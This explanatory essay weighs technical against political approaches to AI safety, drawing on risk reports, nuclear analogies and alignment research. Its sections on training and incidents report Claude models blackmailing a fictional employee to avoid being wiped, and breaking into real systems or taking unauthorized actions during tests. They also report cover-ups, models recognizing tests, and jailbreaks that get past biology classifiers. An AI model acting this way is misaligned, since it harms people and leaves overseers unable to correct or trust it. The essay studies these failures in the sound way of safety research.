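# Can safety be built into AI as a technical property, or does it depend on political agreement?

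## What it means to build safety in, and what it means to agree on it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Some people in the field think engineers can design safety into a system, much as they design strength into a bridge, while others think safety depends on what companies and governments agree to do and not to do.

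Nearly everyone wants to prevent AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A developer can pursue this aim with technical safety measures, which are changes to an AI system, or to the software and hardware around it, that make harm less likely. The developer might remove dangerous biology from the text the system learns from, train the system to refuse certain requests, or screen its conversations. Governments can pursue the same aim through political agreement, meaning a rule or promise that binds people, companies or states, whether a law, a treaty, an accord or a voluntary commitment. In this case, the agreement would be a binding rule on who may release which systems, and after what checks.

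Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a fuller set of duties in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have to test their models for a defined list of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and show how they had reduced those risks. They would also have to publish the findings and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them.

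A technical measure holds only if it works on requests its designers never saw, covers every route to the system, and withstands deliberate attempts to break it. Even then, it binds only the developer who installs it. An agreement has to cover everyone able to build or release such a system, its terms must be exact enough to tell compliance from breach, and someone must be able to detect and penalize breaches. Each approach depends on the other. A developer under Anthropic's proposed rule would need some working measure to show the agency, and a good filter at one company doesn't make a rival's system safer if that system lacks it.

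### How a model learns its behaviour

The model is the trained network itself, apart from the product, the users and the institutions around it. It consists largely of parameters, often many billions of numbers, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program scores the predictions with a loss:

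L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the parameters, x_t for the token that came next, and p_θ for the probability the network gave it. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to the right tokens. After each batch of text, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this at scale takes vast computing power, called compute. The same parameters come to encode grammar, organic chemistry and the layout of a laboratory protocol, because all of them help to predict text.

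In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. According to Bengio and colleagues, post-training techniques account for a growing share of recent gains in capability, meaning what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to.

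Developers write the examples and scoring rules used to train a language model, but they don't write its behaviour directly. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line that does a given thing and change it. For some programs, the engineer can also write a specification, which states precisely what behaviour or outcomes are acceptable, and carry out formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification under stated assumptions. A language model contains no line that forbids help with pathogens. Training makes the model likely to refuse on inputs that resemble the training examples, but people have to find out how far that tendency extends to other inputs.

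Developers can add safety measures at each stage. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the pretraining data. The filtered models kept their general abilities and scored low on proxy tests of knowledge relevant to biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

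Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took the idea further by adding steps of gradient ascent between ordinary training steps on filtered text. These steps change the parameters to raise the model's loss on unwanted material. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. By contrast, attackers can quickly reverse "unlearning" that a developer applies after pretraining. The experiment used a small model and medical literature as its test subject, so it is evidence that developers can make an attack require more data, but it does not establish that they can prevent one.

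A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also screen the traffic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to detect risky biology in requests and outputs. When one detects it, the request goes to a less capable model. Risky biology is hard to separate from useful biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and in August 2026 narrowed the classifier enough to cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Blocking doctors and students is part of what is often called the alignment tax, the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer. As an example of the benefit, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked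 misuse of its AI*, reported that the company's systems had stopped a request for help with a grant application for research to alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity.

All of this guards against misuse, which is a separate problem from alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A model that did exactly what every user wanted would help a poisoner as readily as a vaccine researcher. A model with effective biology filters could still pursue a goal that nobody gave it, even when its user is honest. The two problems overlap when the developer's intention conflicts with the user's, because a model that refuses the user's request is following the developer's intention instead.

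Misuse and alignment also call for different evidence. For misuse, testers ask how hard a person must work to get past the safeguards. For alignment, they ask what the model does when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Alignment testing has two further difficulties. One is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. The other is monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, for instance from its written reasoning.

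### An argument from the 1960s

The dispute over technical and political answers is older than modern AI. Wiesner and York (1964), in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, asked whether better technology could protect a country from nuclear attack. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been chief scientist at the Pentagon. They began with the Battle of Britain, which the defenders won by intercepting no more than 10 per cent of the attacking force, because a bomber that lasted only ten trips could not deliver enough explosive to matter. But an attacker with ten nuclear missiles for every target needs only one to arrive, so a defence that stops 90 per cent of them fails.

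Timing made matters worse, since the designer of a defence cannot start until he knows something about the weapon. The United States planned its Sage system in the 1950s to stop bombers. By the early 1960s the Soviet force included missiles, and a few of them could have knocked out Sage's vital centres and let the bombers through. The next project, Nike-Zeus, was meant to shoot down warheads one by one. Weapons designers responded with decoys and with rockets that released several warheads, and the government abandoned the project. Over the same years both powers grew stronger and less secure. Wiesner and York estimated that a Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s and around 100 million in 1964. They concluded that "this dilemma has no technical solution", and looked to a wider test ban, inspection and eventually disarmament. The Federation of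 American Scientists, which reprinted much of their article that October, also argued, in response to China's first bomb test, that nuclear secrets eventually get out, so only enforced international agreements could stop the weapons from spreading.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in human values or morality. He argued that some problems have no technical solution. His main example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly its full value, say +1. The loss from overgrazing is also about 1, but all n herdsmen share it, so he bears only roughly 1/n. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Better grass would let the pasture support more animals, but it wouldn't change the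 incentive to keep adding them. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with taxes as one example.

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had already argued the other side in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). In a recollection printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he took credit for coining the phrase "technological fix". He argued that solving a social problem requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, whereas a technical project takes far fewer decisions. Borrowing an example from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, he wrote that a safer car would cut traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach careful driving.

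Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that it takes social action to put a fix into effect. The US Congress had made safety standards for new cars compulsory that same year. He thought technology would never replace social engineering, but that it could widen the options and buy time.

Weinberg thought that shelters and other civil defence would steady the nuclear standoff, but the weapons scientists Wiesner and York had argued that Soviet planners would have to treat a large American shelter programme as a possible sign of a coming first strike, and would react. The disagreement was about whether anyone adapts to the fix, as opposing generals do when defences improve but nobody does when cars are made safer. AI has both kinds of problem. A model that gives a wrong drug dose by mistake is closer to the car, while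 people looking for a way round a classifier are closer to the missile designers. Defenders can respond to them faster than in 1964, though. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier in several weeks, while full deployment of Nike-Zeus would have taken until the end of the decade. Developers lose that advantage once a model's parameters are public, because they can no longer change the copies.

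### What a complete safety claim contains

Engineers in aviation or medical devices usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who most need a way to switch off its autonomy.

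"This AI is safe" is incomplete in the same way. The speaker still has to state which harms it is safe against, in which setting, with what probability, and against whose efforts. A nearly complete claim can be put together from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February:

In February 2026, Anthropic ran its models with classifiers screening the most capable ones. Run this way, the models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by helping individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon.

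The answer depends on the harm and the adversary. Anthropic rated the risk from the same leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, as low "but with substantial uncertainty" when the harm was new kinds of weapon and the adversaries were better-resourced teams, some with expert backing.

This claim gives its probability in words, though some of the evidence behind it is numerical. Some of that evidence came from an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. Every plan still contained critical failures. The second score was about 2.5 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections, but the company applied them anyway because it could no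 longer rule out that they were needed.

Anthropic had also estimated earlier that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that worked across the whole subject would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By the arithmetic of 1964, that would be a hopeless defence. Anthropic answers that a novice would need dozens of replies over weeks or months, so a brief opening would give little help. It grants that it is less confident if a single long session would be enough. None of these figures is the probability of an attack, and getting from them to "very low" requires judgement.

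The February claim was wrong, even if the classifiers themselves worked, because part of the traffic did not have the protections it described. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported in August that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its blocking classifiers. From May 2025 to April 2026, they had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and conversed with its models. Some 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately attacked the model. Anthropic then raised its risk rating for this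 category, though not above "low", according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Any report of a setting also needs a date, because a model's responses can change. SecureBio (2026) reported in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. It now runs its 542 expert-written prompts on many models at regular intervals. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent.

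There are four competing views on how to make AI safe. Some people treat safety as an engineering problem, and some want mathematical proof that a system is safe. Others argue that a model can't be safe or unsafe on its own, because its safety depends on the people and institutions around it. Still others think developers should show that AI is safe before making it more capable, especially as they approach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. These groups disagree about what tests can show, what can be proved, whether competing developers will invest in safety voluntarily, and whether outsiders can verify that developers are complying with an agreement.

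## The view that safety is an engineering problem

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had just left as OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build superintelligence and nothing else. SSI holds a very pure form of the engineering view. Its website describes safety and capability as technical problems that its staff will solve "in tandem", through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. The company plans to advance capability as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement does not mention laws, regulators or promises between companies.

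At the launch, Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for moderating content. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* reported the remark and asked whether a system that shows racial bias, makes up answers or deceives its users could still count as safe. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*, Sutskever said the minimum requirement was that the system "will not harm humanity at a large scale", and that other good qualities could come after that.

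There is a strong case for working on AI safety in the laboratory. A treaty can forbid the release of a dangerous model, but it doesn't provide a method for training a harmless one. Without such a method, a ban only delays the danger, and it has to hold everywhere until researchers find one. They would need to do so only once. Every copy of the resulting model would then behave well, even on computers that no inspector visits, unless somebody retrained it.

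Sutskever has also given a reason for pursuing safety and capability together. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models are far worse than people at generalization, meaning applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, and that this limits what models can do. He suggested that it may also explain why alignment is hard, since a model's grasp of human values is fragile and so is its pursuit of them. If he is right, one discovery would improve both capability and safety, and developers would have to give up less of one for the other. But a model that generalized better would pursue a mistaken goal in new situations as dependably as a good one, so the developer would still have to instil the right goal.

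### What outsiders can check about SSI

SSI had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The same forecast said the company had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that a launch was days away and speculation that the model could update its own parameters as it read, but no launch followed. In another forecast, dated 14 November, FutureSearch (2026) found no posts on the company's updates page since it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia in July.

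That announcement is the company's main public statement of progress. SSI said its research had become "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's investment would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The joint press release (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a new research direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, and adds that Nvidia invested after "rare access" to closely guarded work. Nvidia is not an independent reviewer, because it now owns part of SSI and supplies its computers. The release also doesn't describe what Nvidia examined or whether anyone there assessed safety.

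Sutskever told Patel that SSI has "a different technical approach", built on ideas about generalization, but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss one of the principles in detail. His goal is an AI that cares about sentient life, which he thinks may be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, and humans only a small fraction. Sutskever granted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

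Sutskever's plan had also changed since 2024. He now put more emphasis on releasing AI in stages, so that people could see what it was, and said that even a direct attempt at superintelligence would end in a gradual release. He compared the system to a very bright 15-year-old who learns a job by trial and error. Learning after release makes SSI's promise harder to keep, because the model soon differs from the one its developers tested. Their evidence would have to cover how it changes as well as how it started. Sutskever also did not expect the laboratory to do everything. He said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, perhaps through "some kind of agreement or something", and he expected fierce competitors to begin working together on safety.

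Outsiders can therefore verify SSI's funding and its hardware deal, but not whether its safety work is ahead of its capability work. One argument for this secrecy is that a published method for making models more capable would also help less careful developers, but the public still has to take the company's word on safety.

### The nuclear comparison

The comparison with nuclear safety can be taken literally, because some reactors have safety built into their physics. A reactor makes heat by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. Engineers write k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Power holds steady when k is 1 and grows when k is above 1. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the core is from this steady state.

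In a reactor with passive safety, heat lowers the reactivity. To a first approximation,

ρ(T) = ρ₀ + α(T − T₀), with α below zero

where T is the temperature of the core, T₀ its temperature before a fault, ρ₀ the reactivity that the fault added, and α the temperature coefficient. Suppose a control rod slips out, so that ρ₀ is positive. Fission speeds up and the fuel gets hotter. Hot uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, captures them over a wider range of energies. In a water-cooled reactor the water also expands, and thinner water slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they best split uranium-235. Both effects leave fewer neutrons to keep the reaction going. The reactivity is back at zero once the temperature has risen by ρ₀/|α|. With an α of −0.00003 per degree and an added reactivity of 0.003, that takes 100 degrees. No operator, sensor or pump has to do anything.

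Engineers demonstrated this in April 1986 on EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled test reactor in Idaho. With the reactor at full power, they disabled the automatic shutdown and cut the electricity to the coolant pumps. As the core heated up, its reactivity dropped, and its power fell without damage to the reactor. Later that month a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. In that design, steam bubbles in the cooling water raised the reactivity, so a surge in power made the power rise further.

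Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Radioactive fragments in the fuel produce about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, so a passive design also needs cooling that works without electricity, such as water that drains from a tank above the core. At Fukushima in 2011, the chain reactions had stopped before the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, but three cores still melted.

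Licensing requires the designer to convince someone else that the reactor is safe. In the United States, an applicant must analyse a prescribed set of accidents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse the licence. Some of its criteria are numerical. If a conventional reactor loses its coolant, for instance, the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Inspectors then check whether the plant still matches the licensed design. In 2002, checks that the Commission had called for led workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The physics of the core had not changed, but leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin stainless liner to hold in the pressure.

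Sutskever's comparison fits in one respect. Reactor designers plan for rare disasters, and the best of them design reactors that end up safe even if nobody acts. But SSI's public statements describe no equivalent of the reactor licence or the inspector. AI developers have also had lapses like the corroded lid. Anthropic, for example, had left biology filters off on its contractors' platforms without noticing.

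The comparison is weakest at α. Physicists can calculate a temperature coefficient from the measured properties of nuclei and confirm it on a small reactor. Nobody has found a quantity in a trained network that reliably pushes the model back towards safe behaviour as it grows more capable. Sutskever came close to the idea when he told Patel that people tire of one reward and move on to another, and that the answer might be to avoid building the usual kind of reward-seeking agent, but he did not propose a design. Unlike uranium, a capable model with a bad goal could also work around the measures meant to contain it.

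### Shaping behaviour by training

Anthropic has published far more about its methods than SSI, including an account of how it fixed one failure. Its researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas with tools they could use on their own. In one, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reads in a company's email that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why they did so and which training would stop it.

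They concluded that safety training had not prepared the model for the new setting, because nearly all of it consisted of chat without tools. The model instead relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including many stories about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

The team first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI declined to do the wrong thing. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The team then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the AI's choices were as good as before, but it now explained the values behind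 them. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas the AI faced itself.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
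| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right choice | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right choice with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The topic of the advice mattered less than the care taken over the answers. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

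In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was aimed at the blackmail test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which matters because developers do much more training after this stage.

These results are good evidence that developers can change how a model acts in situations they did not train it on. They also show that a test score can mislead developers, because training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov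 and colleagues note that they worked mostly with small and mid-sized models and can't fully explain why some of the methods succeed. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, a colleague, Jack Lindsey, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, has shifted from a long-term effort to understand them completely to problems that need attention now. These include cyber exploits by Claude and other systems against real people, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

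Some of those cases came to light in the summer of 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its own tests. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards so that testers could see what they were capable of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Kutasov's team had written in May that Anthropic had applied the team's methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, but those methods did not remove these two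 problems, whatever their effect on blackmail.

Experiments outside Claude also give mixed results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models a character through fine-tuning and then through reinforcement learning on a written constitution. The trained models answered at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests, and the researchers found no severe misalignment. Milder misalignment became much more common, appearing in 15 per cent of answers from a model with assigned rules, 32.5 per cent with bare rules and 40.5 per cent with rules grounded in values, against 1 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These figures overstate the danger because they include answers that the judge tagged as politically sensitive. Even so, the rules grounded in values did worst, which is some evidence against the idea that reasons work better than bare instructions.

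Lindsey's judgement and Kutasov's results can both be true. After trying many versions, Kutasov's team found particular training data whose effects carried over to particular tests. Lindsey described what usually happens when Anthropic tries to shape Claude. He gives no measured rate, but he draws on later models and real incidents. To promise safety in advance, an engineer needs to know which kind of training will carry over before trying it, and neither Lindsey nor Kutasov's team provides a way to predict this.

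Evan Hubinger, one of Kutasov's co-authors, had written in the post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about later ones.

### Handing the research to AI

Human safety researchers are few and slow, and they may not keep up if AI capabilities advance quickly. The engineering answer is to have AI do safety research too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents studied how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their approach, and they outperformed human researchers.

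In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each already had public benchmarks. The agents devised training methods and data for small open-weight models, and had to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

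h = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s₀ is the safety score before training, s₁ the score afterwards, and 1 a perfect score. On deception the agents' best method reached 85 per cent. A model that began with a score of 0.60 would end at 0.94.

The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They also worked on a model about 4.5 times larger and in an audit that tests the model over many turns, so it is less likely that the agents had merely fitted the benchmarks. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The lack of that test is a serious gap because developers now use such training to make their models more capable.

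These agents had a score to improve. It is harder to judge whether a new and more capable system is safe when no benchmark covers what it might do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a programme in which AI agents do the research behind an overall safety assessment, expressed as a probability, of the next generation of agents. The paper argues that this could produce a badly misleading safety case even if no agent is scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People could trust a dangerous system because of honest mistakes they couldn't spot. The August results don't refute this argument about future research programmes, because those agents worked on faults that people already knew how to measure.

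### What a solution would have to include

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) tries to define what success would consist of. He starts from two premises, that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do so. He asks listeners to keep the two separate, because someone who doubts the first can still agree that the second would be frightening if the first were true. Developers can respond by limiting an AI's options, through monitoring and containment, or by shaping how it ranks the options it has, which is Carlsmith's focus.

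The engineers at EBR-II could cause the accident they feared on a small reactor, but developers can't safely run the decisive test on a superintelligence. If they gave it a real chance to seize power to see whether it declined, a failure might be permanent. They therefore have to get all their evidence from "safe inputs", situations in which going rogue could not succeed, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous situations at the first attempt.

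Carlsmith breaks the task into four parts:

1. The AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and the developer has accurate ways of checking that it does.
2. It is not faking, meaning that it doesn't behave well on safe inputs in order to mislead its developers about what it would do on dangerous ones.
3. Researchers study how behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until they understand it well enough to be justifiably confident about the dangerous inputs the AI will meet.
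4. On those dangerous inputs, the instructions it receives rule out seizing power.

The order matters because, if the AI is faking, experiments on how its behaviour carries over measure only the faked behaviour. Without faking, the third part becomes an ordinary scientific problem that is hard but can be studied by experiment. The second part is difficult to establish when models can recognize tests.

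Developers have made the most progress on the first part of this list. Kutasov's experiments belong to the third, because the researchers trained on one kind of situation and tested on another. They are an early step, since Carlsmith asks for enough understanding to predict the result in advance. The list also makes the engineering view easier to test, because a company that claims to have solved alignment could say which of the four parts it has evidence for. Carlsmith himself says that non-technical matters are also crucially important.

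### Whether safety is ahead

SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capability assumes that someone can compare the two, and they have no common unit. Capability has several rival measures already. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which comes from the loss L that a model has on a text of N tokens:

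perplexity = exp(L / N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. But much recent progress comes from post-training, which can make a model far better at a task without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Safety results use different units, such as the 1 per cent rate in Kutasov's three tests, and there is no way to calculate whether that rate is ahead of a given perplexity.

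Expected harm offers a common scale only if its terms can be estimated. If a model carries out n tasks, misbehaves in a fraction p of them and does harm h each time, the expected harm is n × p × h. If a new model does ten times as many tasks and can do ten times the damage when it misbehaves, its misbehaviour rate must fall a hundredfold to keep the expected harm constant. So a developer can improve its safety scores every year while the expected harm rises. But nobody has the data to estimate h for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a p measured in tests may not hold outside them.

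The best reply is that engineers do not need a common unit for safety and power. A nuclear regulator names particular accidents, sets a limit for each, and requires the analysis before the reactor starts, without measuring whether the reactor's safety is ahead of its power. An AI developer could likewise list the dangerous things a more capable model might be able to do, state what evidence would show that each is under control, and produce that evidence before training or releasing the model. Safety would then be "ahead" in the sense that the evidence came first, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's threshold for help with planning a biological weapon works much like this.

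This answers the objection for dangers that people can name and test in advance. It is weaker for the case Carlsmith describes, where the behaviour that matters can't be tested safely. It also doesn't settle who sets the limits, which matters because a developer that chooses its own can relax them when they become inconvenient. A company could publish its limits without revealing how it trains its models, but SSI has published neither.

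## The view that safety should be proved mathematically

A regulator who sets a limit for each kind of accident still needs evidence that the system stays within it, and tests provide little evidence about rare disasters. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that failures happen less than once in a thousand trials, and about three billion to show that they happen less than once in a billion. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove that an AI system is safe, using a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings.

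*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest version of this view. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They would keep testing AI systems to find faults, but testers can miss serious ones, and an AI that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. For AI that could do as much damage as a failed nuclear plant, they want the developer to supply a proof of safety, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance of harm.

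### The three parts of a guarantee

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, which is separate from the trained network. Given the present state of the world and an action, it returns the states that could follow and what the AI would then observe, with their probabilities. The second is the safety specification. It takes the world model and the AI's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1. That number could be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The third part, the verifier, computes or estimates the number and produces a certificate that outsiders can check. If the number is the probability of no harm, the requirement is

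V(π, m) ≥ 1 − d

where π is the policy, m the world model, V the verifier's result and d the largest acceptable chance of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues add two conditions. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. The specification must express the level of risk that society accepts, ideally settled by "collective deliberation". The proposal therefore includes a political decision, because a proof that a device keeps the chance of a death below one in a million per year can't establish that this is the right limit.

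An insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes wears a pump that reads blood glucose every five minutes, and an AI controller proposes the doses. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore meals and earlier doses. In the world model, the sensor is off by at most 1 mmol/L, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 1 and 3 mmol/L over the next few hours. The specification is that glucose must not fall below 4 mmol/L, because low glucose can cause confusion and then unconsciousness. For a reading g and a proposed dose u, the verifier checks the worst case:

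(g − 1) − 3u ≥ 4

At a glucose reading of 10, the verifier allows any dose up to about 1.67 units. If the controller proposes 2 units, the verifier blocks the dose because glucose could fall to 3. It allows a dose of 1.5 units, because glucose would fall to 4.5 in the worst case.

The pump's verifier checks each dose without examining how the network arrived at it. This avoids the objection, common among sceptics, that nobody can prove much about a network with billions of parameters, but it moves much of the difficulty from the network to the description of the world. Checking outputs works well when a short calculation gives the effect of an action. It is much harder when the AI proposes a business plan or gives medical advice, because the verifier must then trace the consequences through a far larger world model.

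Engineers who want a guarantee about the controller itself can look for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If engineers can show that one exists, they know the system settles where they want it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, proposes training neural networks to find certificates for systems too complicated to handle by hand, which a small, trusted program would then check. No general method can settle every question about every program, but designers can choose systems that are easier to check.

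The paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | Plain language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | A standard set of tests |
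| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Proven simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic with learned concepts inside it | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
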